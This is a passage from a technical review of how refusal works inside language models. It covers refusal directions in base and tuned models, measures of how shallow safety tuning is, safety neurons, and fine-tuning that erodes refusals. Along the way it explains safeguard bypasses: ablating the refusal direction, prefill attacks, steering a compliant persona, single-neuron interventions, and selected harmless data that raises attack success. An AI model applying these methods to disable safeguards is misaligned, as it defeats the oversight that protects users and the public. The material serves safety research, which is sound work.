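One objection is that Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 aren't base models in the old sense. Web text collected after ChatGPT's release contains chatbot refusals. Google also filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data. Qwen 2's pretraining data included instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models, so Qwen 1.5's may have included similar data. Meta trained LLaMA 1 on data from before ChatGPT, so chatbot transcripts can't explain its refusals. Such transcripts might still explain why refusals in the newer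 base models work so much like those in chat models, but it's hard to tell from only one older, less capable model.

How often a base model refuses also depends on the prompt. Pythia 12B, whose pretraining data is public and predates ChatGPT, refused 13% of harmful requests in a bare dialogue format. When the prompt also described a helpful and polite AI assistant, the model refused all of them, although many of these refusals were again claims of incompetence. People online often reply to requests by saying they can't help, and base models may be imitating them. Different prompts may partly explain why *How I Aligned Your Model* found a refusal rate near zero in base models while other studies find rates of up to a half.

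In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the network responsible for refusal. The base versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B refused 48%, 35% and 16% of one set of harmful requests. In these models, the researchers found small sets of MLP neurons, less than 1% of the total, with a large effect on refusal. When they switched off all the other MLP neurons, the models refused every request, and when they switched off only the small sets, the models refused none. Switching off the same number of random neurons had much less effect.

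The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because the search optimized for this result by rewarding the chosen neurons for producing refusals and the rest of the network for producing harmful answers. Repeated searches on the same model also found different sets of neurons, with an overlap of only 26%. The experiments therefore show that a refusal mechanism can be built from neurons already in the base models, but not that the models normally refuse through one small circuit.

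### Carrying a direction from one model to another

If tuning merely strengthened a direction that the base model already used, that direction should also control refusals in the tuned model. Du and colleagues tested this on four tuned models by removing a direction for harmful requests and adding it for harmless ones.

| Tuned model | Harmful requests refused | With its own direction removed | With the base model's removed | Harmless requests refused with its own added | With the base model's added |
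|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning only | 99% | 79% | 99% | 100% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 98% | 1% | 95% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 98% | 0% | 87% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | 85% | 4% | 13% | 68% | 27% |

Du and colleagues conclude that tuning changes the refusal direction and that the base model's direction has little effect after tuning. That is right for Llama 3.1 Instruct and Gemma, but in Qwen, removing the base model's direction worked nearly as well as removing the chat model's own.

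The asymmetry is clearest in Gemma. In the 2024 experiments, the refusal direction from the chat model controlled refusals in the base model, but in Du and colleagues' experiments, the direction from the base model had little effect on the chat model. Their own tables cover only transfer from base models to tuned models, and they rely on the 2024 experiments for transfer from tuned models to base models.

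A general rearrangement of the activations during tuning can't easily explain the failures. Du and colleagues also found the direction that separates true statements from false ones, and it carried over well. On Llama 3.1 Instruct's activations, a classifier built from the base model was 81–99% accurate, depending on the topic, compared with 82–99% for one built from Instruct itself.

A more mundane explanation is that the base model's direction captured refusal poorly. Llama's base model refused only 21% of the harmful requests, and removing its own direction lowered this to 17%. When a model rarely refuses, the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests will mostly reflect what the requests are about, so it may miss a refusal mechanism that the base model has. This makes the failed transfers weaker evidence that tuning built a new mechanism.

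In the Llama models, removing the fine-tuned model's refusal direction from Instruct cut refusals from 98% to 36%, and adding it made Instruct refuse 98% of harmless requests. Different developers tuned the two models from the same base model. The fine-tuned one comes from the Tülu 3 project at the Allen Institute for AI, while Meta tuned Instruct. Their directions are nevertheless partly interchangeable, which suggests that pretraining limits which directions tuning can use for refusal. Similar wording in the two developers' refusals could also have contributed.

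### Following refusal through the training stages

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) tracks the refusal direction through the published versions of OLMo 2 1B, from the base model through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The base model rarely refused, and removing the direction had a negligible effect. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all of the 60 test requests, and removing the direction did have an effect. From that stage onward, the direction was almost the same as in the final model, although removing it had a larger effect after DPO than before.

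In this model, supervised fine-tuning seems to have produced a working refusal direction, and the later stages kept it. Other training recipes may change the direction more. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports that three training methods each turned it away from the base model's direction and from one another's. Labunets studied only the finished base model, so the results don't show whether anything like the direction appeared and disappeared earlier in pretraining.

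Labunets also proposes a reason why refusal concentrates in so few dimensions, which is that refusals in training data tend to start with the same words. For a refusal whose first token is k, the gradient of the training loss with respect to the final layer's activation is

g = W(p − eₖ),

where the columns of W are the vectors for each token in the vocabulary, p contains the model's predicted probabilities, and eₖ has a 1 for token k and 0 elsewhere. Training moves the activation against this gradient, and so towards the vector for k. If every refusal starts with "I'm", every harmful request gets a push towards the same vector.

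Stable rank measures roughly how many dimensions a set of vectors occupies. For the first tokens of the refusals, it equals 1/f, where f is the share of refusals that begin with the most common first token. It is 1 if every refusal starts the same way and 4 if the refusals are split equally among four openings. If 70% of refusals start the same way, it is about 1.4, however varied the rest are.

To test this, Labunets trained the final OLMo model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, with between 1 and 16 different openings for the refusals, and compared the models at the point where each first refused at least 60% of the questions. With more varied openings, the activations spread over more dimensions and removing a single direction had less effect. The experiments were small, used a small model, and didn't include attacks that remove several directions. Still, they suggest that refusal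 is narrow partly because of how developers word it, even if pretraining supplied the distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

Pretraining can also change how later training affects refusal, even when models refuse about equally often beforehand. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) continued pretraining two copies of an early version of OLMo 2 1B on 500 million tokens, one on web text and the other on text about safety. The safety text included harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and criticism of those drafts. After identical supervised fine-tuning, the copies refused about equally often. The same DPO training on general preferences then reduced refusals by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text copy and 24.0 in the safety-text copy. Placing the safety text earlier in pretraining didn't give the same protection. The study measured only behaviour,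 so it is unknown whether the difference involves the refusal direction.

### Different kinds of refusal

The method of subtracting averages always yields exactly one direction, even if refusal occupies several. An alternative account, by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), describes refusal as a cone. Given directions r₁ and r₂, a cone contains every combination

a r₁ + b r₂, with a and b not negative,

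and the claim is that any direction inside it can control refusal. A model could then have several effective refusal directions, of which the subtraction finds one. It would also be possible for tuning to widen a cone that the base model already had, so that directions found before and after tuning differed even though they belonged to the same structure.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B. Some of these refusals concerned safety, while others concerned questions with missing information or tasks that a chatbot can't perform. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4–0.6, and a few pairs were nearly at right angles. Yet adding any of the directions had much the same effect on how often the model refused. The choice of direction mainly affected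 the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for clarification.

Removing the directions distinguished between them better. Without the safety direction, the model nearly stopped refusing on safety grounds but still refused about 30–50% of the other kinds of request. Joad and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many simpler features, only a few of which are active at once. They found a core of features shared by the different kinds of refusal and a larger number specific to one kind or style.

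Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, controlled the subject matter more tightly by writing 213 sets of four similar requests. In each set, one request asks about something that doesn't exist or that the model can't know, one is unsafe, and the other two are answerable versions of these. Across six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a peak cosine similarity of 0.70–0.79.

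Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a component of 0.92–0.95 along the line midway between them. This adds no evidence beyond the directions' cosine similarity, s, because the component always equals √((1 + s)/2). Even two directions at right angles would give 0.71. Their classifier tests are more informative. A classifier trained to recognise unsafe requests was 80–86% accurate at recognising unknowable ones, but one trained on unknowable requests was only 58–63% accurate on unsafe ones, where guessing would give 50%. The safety direction therefore seems to contain more of what the two kinds of refusal have in common.

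### Recognising harm without refusing

A model may also recognise that a request is harmful without refusing it. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found separate features for harm and refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The harm features respond to particular kinds of content, such as violence or drugs, and help activate the refusal features. Turning down the harm features lowered the probability that a reply began with "I", the usual start of a refusal, by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama. Turning down random features lowered it by 0.06 and 0.04.

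*HARC* (2026) likewise reports that the directions for harmfulness and refusal separate in certain layers across five model families. It suggests that some attacks succeed by suppressing the refusal direction while the model still represents the request as harmful. Arditi and colleagues found that an attack string suppressed the refusal direction, and they present this as contradicting earlier work, which found that such strings barely affected a model's representation of harmfulness. The separation *HARC* reports could reconcile these results if the two studies measured different directions.

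The separation would also explain the mixed results for base models. Pretraining could teach a model to represent harm, which would explain why base models' activations align with a chat model's direction. Tuning could then connect that representation to refusal, or strengthen a weak connection. The direction would control refusals only in base models where the connection already existed, as in Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 but not OLMo 2. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by measuring both directions at every stage of one model's training.

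Refusal can also depend on the persona a model adopts. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, found a direction for a compliant persona and added it at layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B. The refusal rate on 313 harmful requests fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, but 56.2% of the model's replies were incoherent or otherwise degenerate, so it did not become reliably helpful with these requests. The persona direction was nearly at right angles to the refusal direction, so adding it didn't simply cancel the refusal direction.

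Zhong and Li restored refusals to 96.8% by removing the persona direction at layer 20, but this largely undid their own intervention because they had added the direction at that layer. Removing it two layers later is a better test. Refusals then recovered to 85.9%, while removing a random direction there left them at 1.6%. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the persona lowered refusals less, from 69.0% to 31.9%. Adding the refusal direction early in the network didn't restore refusals in either model, but adding it late restored them at least partly. Apparently, the model can compute a signal to refuse without that signal causing a refusal.

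A persona that controls refusal would fit the behaviour of Pythia, which refused far more often when the prompt described a polite assistant. If such a persona exists, removing one direction is an incomplete test of whether a model would help. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that writing out a chain of thought disrupts simple steering of refusal, which further complicates the test for reasoning models.

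### What the direction can reveal about abilities

If a tuned model inherited its refusal direction from the base model, then tuning reused an existing mechanism for refusing. We still couldn't tell whether tuning also erased knowledge, because the publisher's guarded and wiped chatbots could both have inherited the same direction.

Du and colleagues directly compared how the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B process factual knowledge. They gave both models pairs of statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and "The city of Paris is in France". They then copied activations from the run on the true statement into the run on the false one and recorded where this made the model more likely to answer "true". The resulting maps for the two models correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of facts. Activations copied from the base model into a tuned model almost always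 worked too, so the tuned model could still use the base model's representations. Copying in the other direction often failed, which suggests that tuning had added new representations alongside the old ones. These results may not apply to refusal, because safety tuning is meant to change when a model refuses, not what it knows about cities.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) tests something closer to hazardous knowledge, using WMDP's biology, chemistry and cybersecurity questions both as multiple choice and without answer options. Removing the refusal direction made refusals less likely on the open questions that the models mostly refused. On the multiple-choice version, removing it left the probability of the correct letter essentially unchanged.

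So refusal didn't limit the multiple-choice scores. Requiring the models to choose a letter had already bypassed it, so they could use whatever knowledge they had with the refusal direction intact. This is consistent with safety tuning suppressing knowledge rather than erasing it, because a model can refuse an open question and still pick the right answer from a list. But a model that had lost some of its knowledge would also score the same with and without its refusal direction, so ruling out erasure still requires the base model's score on the same questions.

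## Three senses in which safety tuning is shallow

Many researchers describe safety tuning as shallow, but they use the word for three different claims, so the label alone isn't clear evidence that tuning suppresses abilities instead of removing them. Tuning is shallow in the response if it changes only the first few tokens of a reply. It is shallow in the weights if it changes them so slightly that the earlier computation survives. It is shallow in the components if most of its effect comes from a small share of the model's neurons, layers or attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer).

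Tuning can be shallow in one of these senses without being shallow in the others. Suppose the publisher retrains every weight in its chatbot, and the only result is that replies about the ending now begin with "I'm sorry". That tuning is shallow only in the response. A tiny adjustment to every neuron would be shallow in the weights but not in the components. If one altered neuron stopped the chatbot whenever it was about to write "gardener", even on the third page of a reply, the tuning would be shallow in the components but not in the response.

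### The first few tokens

To measure depth in the response, researchers give the tuned model and its base model the same request and the same partial reply, then compare their probabilities for the next token. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. At position t it is

KL(t) = Σ π(v) log(π(v)/π₀(v)),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, π is the tuned model's probability and π₀ is the base model's. It is 0 if the two models agree exactly. The table gives invented figures for the publisher's chatbot when someone asks who killed Lord Ashby, with only two possible tokens at each step.

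| Reply so far | Possible next tokens | Base model | Tuned model | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | "I'm", "The" | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.1 | 1.76 |
| "I'm" | "sorry", another word | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.04 |
| "The" | "gardener", another word | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.85, 0.15 | 0.01 |

The tuning has changed the first token and almost nothing else. After "I'm", even the base model would probably apologise, because its pretraining text contains so many apologies. After "The", the tuned chatbot names the gardener nearly as readily as the base model does, so anything that makes it start with "The" instead of "I'm" also gets the answer.

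Qi and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) summarises the finding: safety tuning mainly changes the probabilities near the start of the reply, and a model that has begun to comply usually carries on. Prefill attacks exploit this weakness by starting the reply with the opening of a harmful answer, which the model then continues. A base model that has begun to refuse also tends to carry on refusing.

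Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, measured the divergence between the instruction-tuned and base versions of Llama 3.1 8B. On harmful requests, it fell from about 1.8 at the start of the reply to about 0.5 within 20 tokens. The divergence reflects every difference between the two versions, including tone and formatting, so safety tuning accounts for only part of it.

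A low average divergence at later positions is also weaker evidence that knowledge is intact than it seems. Suppose tuning had erased the killer's name, cutting the probability of "gardener" after "The" from 0.9 to 0.05. The divergence at that token would be about 2.0. But if the predictions for the other 19 tokens of a 20-token answer stayed the same, the average would be only 0.1. A model can predict most words in an answer without knowing the facts, so losing a fact barely affects the average.

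### Why the change gathers at the start

Lyu and colleagues attribute the pattern to autoregressive consistency, their term for a language model's tendency to continue a reply the way it began. In their formal version, for any small number ε, there is a position after which the base model assigns every actual next token a probability above 1 − ε.

This matters because supervised fine-tuning pushes up the correct next token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. In the publisher's case, the base model gives "I'm" a probability of 0.1, so the push is 0.9. After "I'm", it gives "sorry" a probability of 0.8, so the push is 0.2. Tokens that are already nearly certain get almost no push. Lyu and colleagues prove that, under their assumption and with small enough training steps, both supervised fine-tuning and DPO leave the later probabilities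 close to the base model's.

Real text doesn't satisfy the assumption. Lyu and colleagues took 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and measured the probability that Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B gave to each successive token. It rose sharply over the first few tokens and then levelled off, apparently at around 0.5. That is high for ordinary prose, where several next words are often plausible, and they present this result only as a softer version of their assumption. But an average probability of 0.5 means an average push of 0.5, half the largest possible. A refusal also has many more late tokens than early ones. So the theorem helps explain why the first tokens change most, but not why later ones would hardly change at all.

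The choice of training examples may explain the rest. Ordinary refusal examples don't include replies that start to answer and then stop, so the chatbot learns how to continue a refusal that begins with "I'm" but gets no practice at refusing once it has begun an answer with "The".

An experiment by Lyu and colleagues fits this explanation. They gave Llama 2 7B Chat three kinds of further safety training, then tested the resulting models with harmful text placed either at the start of the reply, as in a prefill attack, or at a random point in a refusal. The table gives attack success rates for 25 and 100 tokens of harmful text.

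| Further training | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text within a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3%, 84.3% | 76.6%, 85.8% |
| Refusals that follow a harmful opening | 3.8%, 20.9% | 18.4%, 34.3% |
| Refusals that resume after a harmful interruption | 6.5%, 21.2% | 2.7%, 5.9% |

Further training on ordinary refusals left the model very vulnerable, even when its reply had already begun with a refusal. Training it to refuse after a harmful opening, a method from Qi and colleagues, worked well against prefill attacks but less well against interruptions. Training on interrupted refusals worked against both. It also reduced the success rate of an automated search for attack strings, which alters the request rather than the reply, from 34.5% on the original model to 2.5%.

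Bach and colleagues instead argue that safety tuning is shallow because the training signal fades along the reply, as later tokens depend on a longer context. However, training the model to refuse late in a reply worked well once the examples put refusals where the model had given them low probability, which suggests that position alone isn't the obstacle.

### What tuning does to later tokens

Bach and colleagues also tried to find where the base model's preferences survive tuning by looking for "base-favored" tokens, to which the base model gives a higher probability than the tuned model. These were more common after harmful requests than after ordinary ones, at about 45 versus 30 in the first few positions and 35 versus 25 after the fifteenth. Most were line breaks, punctuation and other formatting, not harmful words.

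The definition of base-favoured tokens doesn't support Bach and colleagues' view that these tokens are a sign of incomplete training. A model's probabilities sum to 1, so whenever two models' probabilities differ, each model must give some tokens a higher probability than the other does. If tuning cut the probability of "gardener" from 0.9 to 0.01, "gardener" would count as base-favoured even though the tuning had done what the publisher wanted. The analysis also compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with the tuned version of Llama 3, so some differences may not come from tuning.

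Their intervention is more informative. While the tuned Llama 3.1 8B wrote its replies, they reduced the score of each base-favoured token by

α × (base model's score − tuned model's score),

where α sets the strength. This exaggerates the change that tuning had already made. Prefill attacks then succeeded 0.2% of the time, down from 47.5%, while the model's score on MMLU, the exam benchmark, fell only from 68.0 to 66.8. The attack fixed the first four tokens of the reply, so the improvement came from later ones. Apparently, tuning had already moved the later tokens in a safer direction, but often not far enough to stop the answer.

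Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, trained models in a way that moves later tokens further. They ran DPO in three stages, starting with the preference pairs that the model found easiest, and after each stage they replaced DPO's frozen copy with the latest version of the model. To measure the effect, they took harmful answers and calculated the suppression of each token,

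δ(t) = log π_before(yₜ) − log π_after(yₜ),

where yₜ is the token at position t. Unlike KL divergence, this considers only the token that actually appears in the harmful answer. The "before" models weren't base models either. They were tuned models whose refusals somebody had removed.

Between positions 20 and 100, suppression averaged 3.3 after ordinary DPO and 9.0 after the staged version. These are logarithms, so ordinary DPO made a typical harmful token about 27 times less likely, and the staged version made it about 8,000 times less likely. By this measure, even ordinary DPO isn't very shallow in the response, because the rejected responses in its training data were harmful answers, and DPO lowers the probability of their later tokens as well as their first ones. Replacing the frozen copy probably contributed to the staged version's greater suppression, since DPO keeps the model close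 to that copy and each replacement lets the model move further from where it started.

A model can suppress one version of an answer without refusing, because it might give the same information in other words. Prefill attacks succeeded on 34–60% of attempts after ordinary DPO, depending on the model, and still succeeded on 15–29% after the staged version.

Kumar and colleagues also provide a real example of tuning that changes the weights narrowly but affects tokens 100 positions into a reply. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to some of them. They corrected only two kinds of matrix in the attention layers, and each correction could respond to only 16 directions in the activations, out of thousands.

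### A wrapper around an old skill

The idea that tuning is shallow in the weights owes much to experiments on small models with known skills. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to count how often a given letter appears in a string. In one version, the model nearly always counted "a" during pretraining. They then fine-tuned it to count "b", using strings that contained exactly one more "b" than "a", so it could get every answer right by counting "a" and adding one. The researchers call this kind of small addition to an old skill a wrapper.

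In a model fine-tuned with a low learning rate, removing only 5–15 neurons brought back the ability to count "a" and made the model worse at counting "b". A simple classifier could also read the number of "a"s from the fine-tuned model's activations, although the model no longer output it. The classifier did worse when the learning rate was higher, so heavier fine-tuning seems to have damaged the old skill.

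Jain and colleagues then retrained the fine-tuned models to count "a". A comparison model that had previously learned to count only "b" needed about 4,500 steps to learn this. Models that had practised counting both letters in pretraining needed 100–1,000 steps, and models that had counted almost nothing but "a" needed about 3,000. The relearning ratio R, the number of steps needed to regain a skill divided by the number needed to learn it for the first time, is about 0.02–0.2 for the models that had practised both letters and 0.67 for the others. These ratios are rough because the comparison model succeeded only at the higher learning rate. A ratio of 0.67 looks more like removal than suppression, yet deleting a few neurons could bring the same skill back, so relearning time can overstate how much of a skill fine-tuning has removed.

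The experiment also made a wrapper unusually easy to learn, because the model could solve the new task by adding one to its old answer. In a second experiment, Jain and colleagues fine-tuned models that write simple children's stories to stop including plot twists, then trained them to include twists again. After 30 steps of retraining, 44–88% of their stories contained a twist, compared with 31% for a model whose pretraining stories had none.

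Those percentages are weak evidence. Nearly all of the published figures are multiples of one sixteenth, so each probably rests on only 16 stories. In some cases, up to 69% of stories still had a twist before any retraining. The training loss is better evidence, because it fell within 30–300 steps to a level that the comparison models never reached.

### Safety tuning in a controlled setting

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) used a similar artificial setting to study refusal. Each input combined an instruction with some text, and whether it counted as unsafe depended on the combination, just as "design" is a harmless instruction for a bicycle but not for a bomb. A small model was trained first to follow the instructions, and then to answer unsafe combinations with a single blank token. The study compared three methods for this second step: supervised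 fine-tuning, DPO and a form of unlearning.

If W is the matrix of weights in a layer before safety tuning and ΔW is the change, the layer turns an activation h into

(W + ΔW)h = Wh + ΔWh.

For safe inputs, ΔWh was close to zero. For unsafe inputs, it was larger and pointed mostly in directions that Wh couldn't reach. For example, suppose the activations in the publisher's chatbot have two entries, one for the subject and one for whether the question asks for a spoiler. W passes on only the first entry, and ΔW passes on only the second. "How long is the novel?" has the activation (3, 0), and the layer outputs (3, 0) both before and after tuning. "Who killed Lord Ashby?" has the activation (3, 2), and the layer outputs (3, 0) before tuning and (3, 2) afterwards. Later layers can treat the 2 as a signal to refuse, but the output still contains the 3 that represents the subject.

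Jain and colleagues strengthened refusals by adding more than the full ΔW, with little effect on safe inputs. They also found that ΔW barely changed the activations for successful attacks, so the layer processed those attacks like safe inputs.

This offers a mechanism for nested failures. If ΔWh is close to zero in every layer for some attack, the tuned model will respond to it as it would have before safety tuning. Any attack that succeeds this way should therefore also succeed against the earlier version. The argument doesn't extend to models from different companies, because they don't share W.

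The artificial setting probably exaggerates how simple the change is. Every refusal was the same token, and Labunets's experiments suggest that refusal takes up more dimensions when its wording varies. The researchers also compared Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with their chat versions. They found that activations for safe and unsafe requests formed separate clusters in the chat versions, as they did in the small model. But the chat versions had gone through all of Meta's later training, not just safety tuning.

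### Slight changes across many neurons

A slight change to the weights can still involve most of a model's neurons. Lee and colleagues (2024) argued that DPO makes models less toxic by turning down a few neurons that promote toxic words. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this on four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*. In each original model, they set the 256 neurons that most strongly promote toxicity to their average activations after DPO and left the rest of the model unchanged. If Lee and colleagues were right, this should have reproduced most of DPO's effect.

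| Model | Toxicity before DPO | With 256 neurons changed | After DPO | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.210 | 23.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.191 | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.241 | 3.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.245 | 2.5% |

The earlier account fits GPT-2 Medium best, but even there it leaves three quarters of the effect unexplained. DPO barely changed each neuron's output weights, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 between the weights before and after tuning. But those small changes slightly shifted activations throughout the network. Between 52% and 58% of neurons shifted towards less toxicity and the rest towards more, and that small majority made the model less toxic.

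Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that reduced toxicity into four groups and changed all of them at once. This reproduced about 85% of DPO's effect in Llama and 94% in Gemma, and exceeded it in the other two models. This is unsurprising because the groups appear to contain over half of all the neurons and leave out those that worked against the reduction. Even so, DPO was shallow in the weights of these models but not in the components. However, the experiments tested whether models continued a text with toxic language, and refusal may work differently.

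### How few components carry refusal

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, found that refusal and other safe behaviour depended on a smaller share of neurons. They compared versions of Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B from before and after safety training by DPO, and ranked the neurons by how much their activations differed. While the earlier version wrote its reply, they replaced the activations of the top 20,000 neurons, 3–6% of the total, with those from the safety-trained version.

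The researchers report that this restored over 90% of the trained model's safety. Their scores imply that it recovered 81–102% of the improvement from DPO on the test set they used to choose the number of neurons, and 71–82% on two other sets, HarmBench and JailBreakLLMs. Replacing the activations of 20,000 random neurons from the same layers had no effect. However, the training method could only rescale the activations of MLP neurons, so the result doesn't show where in the model refusal would be located after a developer's full safety tuning.

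*Beyond Shallow Alignment* cites two more extreme results. Huang and colleagues (2026) traced safety in Llama models to 50 attention heads, and Kazemi and colleagues (2026) bypassed refusals by intervening on a single neuron. These numbers conflict less than they appear to, because Chen and colleagues looked for enough neurons to make an unsafe model safe, while Kazemi and colleagues looked for a way to make a safe model fail. Safety can require many neurons working together and still fail when one of them is disrupted.

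Experiments in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* show that concentration depends on both the training method and the base model. The paper used three methods to train three base models to refuse: supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with written reasoning before each decision, and ORPO, a preference method that doesn't need a frozen copy of the model. It then copied activations between runs on harmful and harmless requests to see which components affected refusal.

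In Llama 3.1 8B, one attention head near the end of the network had the largest effect on refusal after ordinary fine-tuning. A single MLP layer dominated after training with reasoning, and the effect was spread across several MLP layers after ORPO. In Gemma 2 9B, refusal was distributed fairly evenly across the components tested after ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO, but unevenly after training with reasoning. In Qwen 3 8B, MLP layers dominated after all three methods.

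For each model, the table gives the attack success rate on 2,000 disguised harmful requests and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model refused.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.5%, 6.0% | 59.1%, 0.4% | 51.2%, 17.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47.8%, 59.6% | 44.2%, 36.0% | 35.3%, 62.4% |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 45.3%, 42.8% | 38.6%, 0.8% | 36.6%, 24.0% |
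| ORPO | 21.8%, 34.4% | 3.4%, 31.6% | 18.8%, 32.0% |

Distributing refusal across many components didn't guarantee robustness. Ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO spread refusal about equally evenly across Gemma's components, but attacks succeeded 44.2% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.4% after ORPO. ORPO also used a different set of prompts, so the training method may not explain the whole gap.

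### Whether safety tuning acts on earlier layers

Tuning might also be concentrated in particular layers. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned copies of an already instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks: refusing harmful requests, school maths, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and calling software tools. Chopra used sparse autoencoders to break the activations into features, and looked for features that the main directions of change switched on or off.

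For refusal training, Chopra counted 30 such features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22 of a 26-layer model. None of the other tasks affected more features at layer 7 than at layer 22. The counts were 10 and 20 for maths, 10 and 10 for sentence pairs, and 10 and 50 for tool use. Chopra concludes that safety tuning disproportionately affects earlier layers.

But those totals depend on how Chopra selected the features. Chopra picked the directions of change that switched unusually many features, then took the top ten features from each. The totals of 30 and 10 therefore reflect three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, not how much each layer changed.

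A more direct measure in the same study supports the opposite conclusion. Chopra used cosine similarity to compare the full set of feature activations before and after training, where a value of 1 would mean their pattern had not changed.

| Task | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.707 |
| School maths | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.708 |
| Sentence pairs | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |

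Refusal training changed the later layer much more than the earlier one, as the other tasks did, and its effect on layer 7 was no larger than theirs. At most, Chopra has shown that the early changes from refusal training had a different structure in one small model.

### Why a small change needn't be an added filter

Erasing knowledge can require only a small change to a model, so even if a few components carry refusal, safety tuning may do more than add a filter to an otherwise unchanged model. Suppose a handful of neurons in the publisher's chatbot link Lord Ashby to the gardener. Tuning could break that link by altering only those neurons. The change would be shallow in both the weights and the components, but the chatbot would no longer store who did it.

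The components that carry refusal may also affect other behavior. Chen and colleagues found that the neurons most important for safety overlapped substantially with those most important for helpfulness, though not with those for abilities such as reasoning. When they set the shared neurons to their activations from helpfulness training, the model became less safe, and activations from safety training made it less helpful. A separate safety filter wouldn't create this tradeoff, because it wouldn't share neurons with helpfulness.

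*Beyond Shallow Alignment* found a similar entanglement in one model. Pushing activations towards refusal in the supervised fine-tuned version of Llama reduced its accuracy on exam questions from 35.5% to zero, while Gemma's accuracy hardly changed. The contrast is hard to interpret because a push of the same size may be much larger relative to Llama's activations than to Gemma's. Safety tuning also doesn't always introduce refusal, since some base models already refuse harmful requests.

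In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) discuss the idea that safety training changes a model's outputs without fully changing its internal representations. They call such accounts "model- and intervention-specific research hypotheses rather than settled explanations", which is a fair description of the evidence from large models.

The counting experiment is stronger evidence for a wrapper because it tested more than location. The researchers knew which skill the model had learned, and when they removed a few neurons, the skill returned. The equivalent test for a large language model would be to disable its refusal components, ask it questions about hazardous subjects, and compare its accuracy with the base model's. Arditi and colleagues came close when they removed the refusal direction, but they tested general abilities rather than hazardous knowledge and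 did not include the base models.

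## What further training undoes, and how fast

Removing a few neurons brought back a counting skill that Jain and colleagues had trained out of a small model. A little more training can also restore a lost skill, and researchers have tried this on much larger models. If the skill returns quickly, most of what it requires was probably still in the weights.

The strength of that inference depends on the training text. Cookery books can't teach the publisher's chatbot who killed Lord Ashby, but reviews of the novel can do so quickly, because a large model can learn a new fact from very few examples. If the publisher trains on reviews, it therefore needs to give the same training to a chatbot that was never trained on the novel and compare the two.

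The comparison chatbot should resemble the original in everything else it learned. If it had never been trained on detective fiction, it might need longer to make sense of the reviews, which would make the original's head start look larger than it is.

Slow relearning is weaker evidence than fast relearning, as the counting experiment showed. It can also happen because a developer made the model hard to train, or because the model is so badly damaged that it learns everything slowly.

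Lost refusals and recovered knowledge need separate measurements, and most fine-tuning studies measure only the refusals.

### Refusals after ordinary fine-tuning

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a handful of examples could stop GPT-3.5 from refusing. Fine-tuning on popular datasets of harmless instructions also weakened refusals, so a customer could do this damage by accident. In 2024, Luxi He and colleagues traced the accidental damage to a small part of the data. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) recount in *Follow the Gradient* that one selected set of harmless examples raised attack success above 70%, compared with 13% for a random set of the same size.

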